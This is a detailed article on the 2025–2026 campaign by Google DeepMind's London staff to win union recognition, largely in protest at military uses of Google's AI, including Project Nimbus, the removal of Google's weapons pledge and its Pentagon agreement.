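# The Google DeepMind union drive in London over military contracts, 2025–2026

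## Google's weapons pledge, its Israeli contract and staff protest before 2025

The Google DeepMind union drive is a campaign by London staff at Google's main AI laboratory to win recognition for two British trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The staff are campaigning largely because they object to military uses of the technology they build. Google declined to recognise the unions in May 2026, and in November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer in Great Britain to recognise a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that about 1,200 London employees would soon vote on recognition, but gave no date.

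### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

DeepMind started as a London company working on what its website called "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms", with early commercial uses in simulations, e-commerce and games. Google bought it in January 2014. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* gives the price as $500 million, while 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, a later investigation that drew on 25 sources, gives it as $600 million. The lab now develops Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. It is still headquartered in London and has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe, according to Computer Weekly.

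When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders reportedly obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. TIME mentioned the promise as background in an August 2024 article, without quoting a contract or naming anyone who had taken part in the negotiations. At the time of the sale, Mobile Marketing Magazine, citing the technology news site The Information, described a different safeguard, an ethics board that Google was setting up as part of the deal so that it would not abuse DeepMind's technology. The two accounts are compatible, since such a board might have enforced a ban on military use, but Google has not published the wording of any ban. The condition is best treated as a credible report of what the founders were told, not as a documented term of the sale.

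It is doubtful that Google's promise to DeepMind ever bound the company. The people who received the promise became Google employees and the lab became Google's property, so no outside party had an obvious reason to enforce it, and nobody appears to have tried. The ethics board met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide ethics policy. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI team, and drew it closer to the main business. By 2024 Google was including DeepMind's technology in its Cloud division's software and selling it to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. One DeepMind employee told TIME that the lab might have been unhappy about military work in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

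### Project Maven and the 2018 AI Principles

The policy that replaced the ethics board came out of a revolt among Google's staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in protest the following month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* puts the number of signatures above 4,000. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, Pichai published the company's AI Principles, AP reported.

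Google's decision not to renew the contract was a large concession, though a smaller step than the cancellation the petitioners had asked for. Pichai mentioned neither Maven nor the petition in his post, so the evidence that the revolt caused the change comes from the sequence of events and from press accounts of a company under pressure. That sequence is hard to explain any other way. It gave Google staff a precedent, because in 2018 enough of them had signed or resigned to change the company's course on a military contract.

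Most of the document consists of seven objectives for AI, such as being socially beneficial and being accountable to people. After these Google listed four kinds of application for which it would not "design or deploy" AI:

- technology likely to cause "overall harm", although where there was a material risk of harm Google could go ahead if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed it;
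- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The weapons pledge, which Google removed in February 2025, consisted of the lines on weapons and surveillance. It was absolute within its scope, because neither line had the exception that Google attached to "overall harm" for cases where the benefits outweighed the risks.

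However, the pledge restricted only certain kinds of technology and left Google free to have armies as customers. Whether the weapons clause applied depended on a technology's main purpose. A missile guidance system would clearly be covered, but a general-purpose data service used by an army and thousands of other customers probably would not. Elsewhere in the same document, Google said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom ones. It also said it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

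It is unclear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage injures nobody by itself, but one could argue that it "directly facilitates" injury if an operator then fires at what it has found. Google itself would decide such questions, as Pichai provided for no outside body to interpret the principles. He called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but also expressed "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

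### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus tested the pledge. Under this $1.2 billion agreement, which dates from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Cloud customers rent storage and processing power in the supplier's data centres, along with the software that runs there. Because Google's cloud software included DeepMind's technology, researchers in London had reason to think Israeli ministries could use their work, whether or not anyone at DeepMind had built anything for Israel.

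A Google spokesperson told TIME that the Nimbus contract is for workloads that Israeli government ministries run on Google's commercial cloud, and that the ministries agree to comply with the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy. The spokesperson added that the work is "not directed at" military, classified or highly sensitive computing relevant to weapons or spying.

The public knows only some of the terms, mostly from journalists who have seen documents. In April 2024 TIME revealed that under the wider Nimbus agreement Google had a direct contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military. Other press reports alleged that the Israeli government requires the country's weapons firms to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. In October 2025 the Guardian reported, from leaked Israeli government documents, that the agreement bars the two companies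 from cutting off or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service.

None of this strictly contradicts Google's statement. A defence ministry can run its payroll on a commercial cloud, and a contract can be "directed at" ordinary office work while the customer also uses it for other things. The statement describes the contract's aim but leaves the actual use open, and Google may be unable to know what that use is. Several of its workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has limited insight into what government customers do on its infrastructure. Google might therefore find it difficult or impossible to check whether a customer is breaking the acceptable use policy, which forbids using its products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". If the Guardian's report is right, Google could do little about a breach even if it found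 one.

### The dismissals and the DeepMind letter of 2024

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 people the next day, saying they had broken its policies by physically impeding other employees' work and keeping colleagues out of company facilities. It dismissed more within a week. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign group behind the sit-ins, put the total at about 50 and said some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Google maintained that everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption.

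DeepMind staff protested more quietly a month later, in an internal letter dated 16 May 2024. Nearly 200 people signed it, about 5% of the lab's headcount, according to TIME, which reviewed a copy and spoke to five people with knowledge of the matter. Those figures imply a workforce of roughly 4,000 across all offices. TIME did not say how many signatories worked in London, so the 5% is a poor guide to opinion among the roughly 1,200 people the union drive now covers. The share is small, though TIME considered it a significant level of unease in an industry that competes hard for top researchers.

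The signatories chose their ground carefully. They named no particular military and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". The links they included were more specific. One led to the April report on Google's contract with the Israeli military, and others to stories alleging that this military used AI for mass surveillance and for selecting targets in its bombing of Gaza. Their argument was that any involvement with the military or with weapons manufacturing damaged DeepMind's standing as a leader in ethical AI and went against both its mission statement and the AI Principles. They asked DeepMind's leaders to:

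- investigate allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- end military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- set up a new governance body to keep military clients from using the technology in future.

The signatories were claiming more than Google had promised in its 2018 principles, which expressly allowed military work, so having a military customer was not in itself a breach. They had a stronger case against an army using Google's services to choose bombing targets or watch a whole population, which would be hard to reconcile with the principles' lines on injury and surveillance. The letter's first request was for someone to find out whether this was happening. The third would have brought back something like the 2014 ethics board, but with a defined role. Together, the three requests amount to the condition that DeepMind's founders had reportedly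 obtained when they sold the company.

Management answered in June, at a meeting for all DeepMind staff. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. She said she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, and had joined the company and stayed because of it. TIME based this account on notes taken at the meeting.

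Ibrahim's assurance closely followed the wording of the 2018 pledge and did not resolve the signatories' main complaint. They were worried about what Google Cloud's customers did with models that DeepMind had designed for general use, and had not accused DeepMind of designing weapons. She responded to that concern by referring them to the policy, but Google's own workers thought the company might be unable to check whether customers followed it. The letter had already addressed Google's public statement on Nimbus, which, the signatories wrote, "does not deny the allegations that its technology enables any form of violence" or unlawful surveillance. One of them told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser" about its meaning.

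Four people familiar with events told TIME that by August, three months after the letter began to circulate, Google had met none of its requests. One of them complained that staff had received "no meaningful response" from the lab's leaders. The letter did not repeat the success of the 2018 petition, but that petition had more than twenty times as many signatures and was followed by dozens of resignations. The signatories had used the internal channel open to them, and management was under no obligation to act on their requests.

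### Joining a union and winning recognition

Under British law, union recognition gives employees more power than a letter does, but joining a union does not by itself bring recognition. Any worker at DeepMind may join a union without asking the employer. Members can get advice from the union and bring a union representative to a disciplinary or grievance hearing, and the law forbids the employer to dismiss anyone for belonging. However many staff join, the employer has no duty to negotiate with the union until it is recognised. Recognition comes either by agreement with the employer or by order of the CAC after a process with several stages. A recognised union negotiates for everyone in a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit, whether or not they are members. The employer must bargain with the union but need not agree to its proposals. Unions seeking recognition therefore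 have to win over more than their own members. In a separate campaign across Google's UK workforce, described in Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, the organisers asked employees to sign a petition because the unions had to show the CAC that a majority of workers favoured their application, which covered pay, hours and holidays. At DeepMind, Steinhorn reported, a successful vote would have the union negotiating for all 1,200 London employees, including non-members.

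## 2025: the pledge is removed and London staff begin to join the union

### The February 2025 revision of the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of its AI Principles without the weapons pledge. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, announced it in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. Much of the post dealt with other matters, including an annual report on AI safety and an update to the company's protocols for its most powerful models. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that the principles would now "focus on three core tenets", which they called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention weapons or surveillance, or say that Google had withdrawn anything from the 2018 text.

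Google had deleted the whole section on applications it would not pursue. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), it instead undertook to apply "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" so that its work fitted users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google still committed to keeping its work consistent with international law, but no longer expressed that commitment as a ban on particular technologies.

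The larger change was in how Google would judge military work. In 2018 it had ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. Manyika and Hassabis now wrote that Google would evaluate specific work by "carefully assessing whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Under that test Google could approve a weapons project if it thought the benefits were large enough, though this does not show that it had decided to build weapons. The change weakened the position of employees who objected to a military contract, because they could no longer cite a rule that the contract broke and could only argue that Google had misjudged the benefits and risks.

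Manyika and Hassabis justified the revision partly on the grounds that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used and countless organisations built on. They also pointed out that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had since published frameworks for safe AI, which companies could use as a common baseline. Finally, they described a global competition for leadership in AI, said that democracies should lead it, and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

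Only the argument about democracies directly concerns weapons. If armed forces are going to use AI anyway, a company that refuses to supply democratic governments may leave them weaker against less scrupulous rivals. But that would justify a narrower change than the one Google made, such as keeping the ban with a conditional exception for democratic governments. Google also had no obvious need to drop the line on surveillance, which had covered only surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Manyika and Hassabis did not say which governments shared the values they listed, or who would decide. Their point about general-purpose technology is weaker, because the 2018 weapons clause already depended on a technology's main purpose and did not cover most general-purpose services.

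Eight months before the revision, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had told staff that the lab would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Manyika and Hassabis neither repeated nor withdrew that assurance, but the revision undercut it by removing the published policy it had echoed. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* attributes the union drive to widespread concern among London staff that Google had abandoned its commitments in 2025.

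### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The drive became public on 26 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had been seeking to join the CWU in recent weeks. They wanted to challenge Google's decision to sell AI to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government, according to Christy's Reuters summary, *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). Staff were also unhappy that Google had removed the weapons pledge. Five employees had recently resigned over the Israeli cloud contract and the new AI policy, according to *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* (The Jewish Chronicle, 2025).

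The Financial Times attributed the figure of 300 to people it described only as familiar with the matter. The newspaper also spoke to three employees involved in the effort, and organisers have an interest in reporting a high number. Google, DeepMind and the CWU did not immediately answer when Reuters asked for comment.

It is also unclear what the 300 had done. Tech Monitor reported that they had taken part in discussions, while NDTV's *Google DeepMind UK Workers To Unionise Over AI Sales* reported that they were seeking to join in the coming weeks. None of these accounts gives a number for people who had joined, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate of interest.

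Even on that reading, the number was substantial. About 200 people across all of DeepMind's offices had signed the May 2024 letter, whereas these 300 all worked in London, where the union drive now covers about 1,200 employees. If the estimate was right, roughly a quarter of the eventual group was interested within three months of the revision. Five people reportedly gave up jobs at a leading AI lab, which suggests that some employees were very angry.

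The organisers' aims were broad at this stage. Tech Monitor reported that they were framing the campaign around transparency, workplace rights and ethical oversight, and Middle East Eye reported that they would consider striking if their efforts failed. They had already tried an internal letter, but Google had met none of its requests. A union would be independent of management and might eventually obtain a legal order requiring Google to negotiate.

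Google's spokesperson replied to the Financial Times in general terms: "Our approach is and has always been to develop and deploy AI responsibly." The spokesperson added that the company encouraged "constructive and open dialogue" and that its employees in Britain and elsewhere had long belonged to representative groups, works councils and unions. Middle East Eye reported that the spokesperson also said in the reply that Google complied with its AI principles but that the landscape had changed since 2018.

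This did not answer the staff's complaint. Google could truthfully say that it complied with its principles because it had rewritten them in February, and staff objected to that rewriting, among other things. The quoted remarks also did not address whether Israeli forces were using DeepMind's technology. The remark about unions was accurate, but employees can belong to a union for years without their employer ever bargaining with it.

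### The evidence on DeepMind's technology and Gaza

The staff's main factual claim was that their technology was being used in the war in Gaza. An unnamed engineer told the Financial Times that staff were "putting two and two together" in reaching this belief. The engineer called the technology "cutting-edge AI that we're providing to an ongoing conflict" and said that "people feel duped".

There is good evidence that Google sold the services. In 2024, TIME revealed Google's direct contract with the Israeli military. The Jewish Chronicle listed Israel and the United States among the governments and militaries that buy Google Cloud's services, including DeepMind's technology. Google has disputed what the Nimbus contract is for, but not that Israeli ministries are its customers.

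Journalists had also reported that the Israel Defense Forces used AI to generate targets in Gaza. The Financial Times cited these reports, and NDTV said they had added to discontent at DeepMind. But as the Financial Times and the outlets following it described them, the reports concerned the Israeli military's own conduct and did not name Google as the supplier of the targeting systems.

The link between Google's sales and the targeting was therefore unproved. The Jewish Chronicle noted that it was unclear whether Israeli forces were using technology they had bought commercially or software they had developed themselves. The public evidence fit several possibilities. The military might have run its own targeting software on its own machines and used Google only for office work. It might have run that software on servers rented from Google, with no DeepMind model involved. Or it might have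 used a DeepMind model to sort through intelligence. A DeepMind researcher's responsibility would differ greatly between these cases, and the reports of April 2025 did not show which was true.

"Putting two and two together" fairly describes the engineer's reasoning, which supports some claims better than others. An army at war that buys cloud and AI services probably uses some of them in the war, if only for supplies and paperwork, and "used in the conflict" is broad enough to cover that. The claim that DeepMind's models help to choose whom Israel bombs is much stronger, and would need evidence such as usage records, procurement documents or testimony from someone who had seen the system at work.

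The lack of such evidence does not clear Google either, because armies seldom publish how they select targets and Google may be unable to see what government customers do on its cloud. The Guardian's October 2025 report on the Nimbus terms gave staff more reason to worry about Google's control over its technology, but did not show how Israel was using that technology.

Much of the staff's case would hold even if Israel had written all its targeting software itself. Someone who thinks DeepMind should not supply an army fighting in Gaza can object to the sale alone. The complaint about being "duped" also rests partly on the undisputed removal of the pledge, because researchers had joined while the company had a published ban on weapons work.

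One Google engineer says he lost his job over his protest against the company's military work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* (2026) describes how he handed out flyers around DeepMind's London offices that read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" and asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?" He also emailed colleagues about the decision to drop the weapons pledge and urged them to unionise. His legal claim, which became public in May 2026, alleges that Google dismissed him unfairly and discriminated against his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. The claim gives only his account of why Google dismissed him.

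### The separate campaign across Google UK

DeepMind's staff were joining United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the CWU's branch for technology workers. UTAW was already running another recognition campaign at Google with Unite, a large general union. Unite (2024) announced that campaign's formal launch in August 2024, eight months before the Financial Times reported on the DeepMind union drive. The campaign sought recognition for Google's UK employees, who number about 7,000 including those at DeepMind, according to Muvija M (2026) in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*.

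CWU's *Google Workers* traces this campaign to the mass layoffs of early 2023, when an organising committee of employees, helped by officials of both unions, delivered letters of concern signed by hundreds of colleagues. The CWU credits these employees with ensuring that Google met the UK's legal minimum for redundancies. It also complains of "ongoing stealth layoffs" since then. When Unite launched the campaign, it also cited repeated reorganisations, pay, performance reviews, and the company's disciplinary and grievance procedures. Neither union cited military contracts as a reason.

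The organisers collected support through Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which was open to anyone Google employed in the UK. The unions aimed it mainly at people who had joined neither of them. They promised that Google would never see the names. They would share them only with the CAC or Acas, the state-funded conciliation service, to check the level of support. People who belonged to both unions would count only once.

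The rules at the time made this difficult. Until April 2026, a union applying to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) had to show that at least 10% of the workers in its proposed bargaining unit were members and that a majority would probably favour recognition, according to the CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). For a single unit of all 7,000 employees, that would have meant about 700 members and more than 3,500 supporters. However, the unions may not have intended to apply for everyone at once. Unite's list of common questions included one about "the bargaining units in Google", in the plural.

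On 21 November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) listed a case titled "Unite the Union, CWU & Google UK Limited". The listing, *CAC Outcome* (2025), confirms that the two unions had made an application, but has only a link to a progress record and a general description of CAC decisions. It does not give a result or identify the workers concerned, so the application cannot be attributed to DeepMind's staff on this evidence.

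The limited evidence suggests that the case was part of the wider campaign. The same two unions were involved, and the employer in the case, Google UK Limited, is also named at the top of the petition. The CWU's members at DeepMind did not vote to seek recognition until May 2026, and the union then called the resulting talks with DeepMind "an historic first". Still, a union can apply on behalf of one group within a company, so the case may have concerned only some of Google's British workforce.

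The unions may have withdrawn the application, the CAC may have rejected it, or it may have stayed open into the following year. The unions had not gained recognition by May 2026, when a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that neither DeepMind nor Google UK recognised a union.

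## January to summer 2026: the Pentagon agreement, the recognition request and Google's refusal

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the protest at DeepMind, which had begun mainly over Israel, widened to include the US military. This was triggered by a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival AI lab. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, so employees there had reason to expect the same demand.

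Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Signatories urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing permission for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter had more than 200 signatures by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). An early count in The Decoder showed about 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, to ask for the same two limits on Gemini.

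These requests were modest and would have left Google free to sell AI to the Pentagon for any other purpose. But the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for insisting on the same limits, and ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

The United States was also at war with Iran. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* cited reports that the US military had used Maven, the programme Google left after the 2018 revolt, to select targets there. One DeepMind worker told the Guardian that the war and the treatment of Anthropic suggested the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner".

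### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to reject a proposed deal to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they came from DeepMind, Cloud and other divisions, and that more than 20 were directors or vice presidents. They went further than the February signatories by asking Google to turn down all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

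They also had a practical objection. Google could not monitor what the military did with Gemini on classified networks, because these are air-gapped (not connected to outside systems). According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, the signatories argued that this left "trust us" as the only safeguard.

News of the signed agreement broke the next day. The agreement amended Google's existing $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), and let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Under that wording, US law rather than Google's own policy limits military use.

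The agreement says Google's technology is "not intended" and "should not be used" for the two uses that Anthropic had refused, which are mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". However, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Another clause, quoted by Tom's Hardware, denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request, including any filter that makes Gemini refuse a lawful military task.

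Legal experts told Nolan that US law allows the authorities to buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans. The agreement's reported wording does not specify how much human oversight of weapons is "appropriate", and Google could not block a lawful use even if it thought the oversight inadequate.

OpenAI appears to have kept more control in its Pentagon deal. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He cautioned that OpenAI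 had published only a small part of its contract and other terms might undermine the guarantee.

Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. In a statement to Gizmodo for *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*, it cited logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance as examples of its government work. It also said it still shared a consensus against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

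Google's examples are uncontroversial, but the reported terms do not limit the Pentagon to them. *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (Joshua Carroll, 2026) quotes a Pentagon statement that described its agreements with AI companies more ambitiously, as a step towards "an AI-first fighting force". Google did not accept all military work. Tom's Hardware reported that it had left a $100 million drone-swarm programme.

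The number of other suppliers gave Google a better argument. By early May seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had agreed to provide AI for classified work, so a refusal by Google might have barely changed what the US military could do. That argument matters less to employees who object to taking part themselves. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too slow and too large to run on a drone. He was more worried that the agreement would set a precedent for later, more capable systems, and that Google would find it hard to tighten the terms once the military depended on them.

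Google did not reverse its decision. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to, though the same researcher said the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful".

The letter to Pichai eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, the researcher said, compared with more than 4,000 for the Maven petition in 2018. The comparison probably understates the discontent. The researcher said some employees did not know about the letter or the deal. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She added that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' bargaining power.

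### The vote of CWU members

Around this time the CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98% were in favour. The published accounts do not give the turnout or the number of voters, so it is hard to judge support across the London office from the result. A result that rounds to 98% requires at least 40 voters. Press descriptions of the number of workers behind the bid ranged from "scores" to "hundreds".

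Sources also disagree about the date of the vote. Joshua Carroll and the Guardian, which cited DeepMind employees, put it in April, but the CWU said on 20 May that it had taken place "earlier this month". April is more likely. The unions sent their request on 5 May, so a May vote would have had to take place in the first few days of the month, over a bank holiday weekend. The CWU may have been referring to when the vote was announced. If the vote was in April, members were responding to reports that Google was preparing a Pentagon deal, and may have voted before it was signed.

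Many headlines nevertheless announced that DeepMind staff had voted to unionise, and Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* presented unionisation as already complete. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize" (*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

Google and the unions were talking about different votes. Union members had voted to ask for recognition, which they could do without involving Google or non-members. Google meant a ballot of all the employees the unions wanted to represent, and nobody had held one. Its statement was accurate, and the headlines made the members' decision look like a decision by the whole workforce.

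### The letter of 5 May and the staff's demands

*Google AI workers demand union recognition over use of technology* (Mickey Carroll, 2026) reports that the recognition request went to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK. It asked Google to recognise the CWU and Unite jointly for DeepMind's London staff, then estimated at about 1,000 people. Google had ten working days to agree or accept an alternative, such as mediated negotiations, before the unions began the legal process for compulsory recognition. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote, "I hope that recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary."

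Staff and the CWU set out what they wanted from Google in public statements, a list of demands and an article by an employee. They sought:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
- restoration of the weapons pledge;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for individuals to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds;
- stronger protection for whistleblowers;
- assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

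The demand about Israel and the US military was the most ambitious. Employees had asked Google in February to rule out two uses and in April to refuse classified work. Now they wanted the company to give up two military customers entirely. Restoring the pledge would not achieve this, because the 2018 principles allowed work for armed forces.

The disagreement over Israel was partly about whether it mattered what the Israeli military used Google's technology for. A DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that management had repeatedly described the use as administrative. The employee said that even administrative work was "helping make genocide cheaper, faster and more efficient".

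In an article for ZNetwork, an unnamed DeepMind employee cited a whistleblower from Google Cloud's customer support, who had said that the Israeli military used Gemini to analyse drone footage. This allegation was more specific than the public evidence of April 2025 because it identified both a model and a task. The employee treated it as confirmation that Israel was using Google's AI directly in Gaza, but the article offered only the whistleblower's account, and analysing footage does not necessarily mean choosing targets.

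The right to refuse work would be a smaller concession, since Google could grant it and keep every contract. It would help a researcher assigned to a military project more than someone improving Gemini for general use. The ZNetwork article acknowledged that engineers can build a model with no military purpose in mind and others can then use it for war. A researcher who wanted no part in that might have to stop working on Gemini. An ethics body could deal with the contracts themselves, but only if it had the power to block them. Google's earlier ethics board for DeepMind reportedly met once.

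ZNetwork reported that the union would seek to negotiate over automation, which most press reports left out. The concern was about the future, since DeepMind had not had layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn.

The same employee argued that Google did not need military contracts, because it was highly profitable and Anthropic had shown that a lab could refuse the Pentagon's terms. Google could afford to lose the revenue, but Anthropic's example is less reassuring because of how the Pentagon retaliated.

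### Research strikes

Alongside the request, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering protests and "research strikes", in which participants would stay in their jobs but abstain from work they expected to significantly improve core products, such as the Gemini assistant. Google relies on a small number of specialists for its next models, so withholding their best work could harm Google more than a day's absence would. But managers might struggle to tell a strike from research that had gone badly, which would protect the participants and also make the protest easier to ignore.

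Some reports listed research strikes as part of the campaign, while Computer Weekly and Middle East Eye said only that staff were considering them. No strike appears to have taken place by early December 2026. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who supported the union drive before resigning over military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford strikes, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

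### The engineer's dismissal claim

News also emerged in May of the legal claim by the DeepMind engineer who had handed out flyers about Israel and urged colleagues to unionise. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* gives his account. After Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, he and several hundred colleagues signed a petition to restore it. Google's HR department then called him to a meeting and "actively discouraged" him from criticising the change or linking the company to Israel's conduct in Gaza. He kept distributing flyers and posters, and says Google dismissed him in September 2025.

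He alleges that Google dismissed him unfairly, discriminated against him for his beliefs and punished him for whistleblowing. He says he was warning that the company was failing to meet its obligations under international law to prevent genocide. Foxglove, a campaign group focused on technology, is supporting him.

A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that this account "does not accurately reflect the facts", but did not specify which facts were wrong. The spokesperson also said Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with its policies. Google could therefore argue that the engineer broke a policy, so the case may depend on whether the company objected to his views or to how he spread them.

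He says his conflict with Google was over his criticism of the company, so the case does not show that Google punished people for joining the union. Google says it respects every employee's right to join a union and does not treat members differently. The case could still discourage others from speaking openly, and several employees who have described the drive to journalists have insisted on anonymity.

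### Google's refusal and the Acas talks

Google answered on 19 May, the last of the ten working days. In a letter to Chadfield, DeepMind's senior leadership declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to continue discussions through Acas, the conciliation service. The next day, a spokesperson told Muvija M that Google had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", called the Acas meeting "a standard next step" and said Google valued its "constructive and direct dialogue" with employees.

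Google described the request as one about pay, hours and holiday, leaving out the military contracts that had prompted it. The wording reflects the legal limits on what a union can compel an employer to negotiate. It also indicated that Google did not regard its customers as a matter for collective bargaining. Employees who spoke to Steinhorn said management later told staff this explicitly. They also said DeepMind had at first tried to discourage support by claiming that unions were not democratic. That objection is weak, because the drive's organisers expected a ballot of the whole office.

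The CWU was more enthusiastic about the Acas offer. In a statement reported in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), it welcomed management's offer to discuss recognition. The union announced that workers' representatives would enter talks with management, and said it expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot of staff in the coming months. A spokesperson said "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees had joined the union in previous months, but gave no figure.

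Google had agreed only to talk about whether and how it would recognise the unions, which was much less than the CWU's announcement might suggest. It had made no commitment to discuss Israel, the Pentagon or the weapons pledge. Agreeing to talk also postponed any application for compulsory recognition. The rules allowed 20 working days for negotiation, a period that would have ended in mid-June unless both sides extended it.

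Neither side appears to have said publicly what happened in the talks, including what, if anything, Google offered or when the talks ended. The talks did not produce a recognition agreement, and in November the unions applied to the CAC.

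## Autumn 2026: the application for compulsory recognition and what a union could bargain over

### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union drive, formally resigned from DeepMind on 20 October 2026 and told the press why. She had joined in May 2023 and worked on routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently, in a team that looked for socially useful applications of AI. She now calls that work "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

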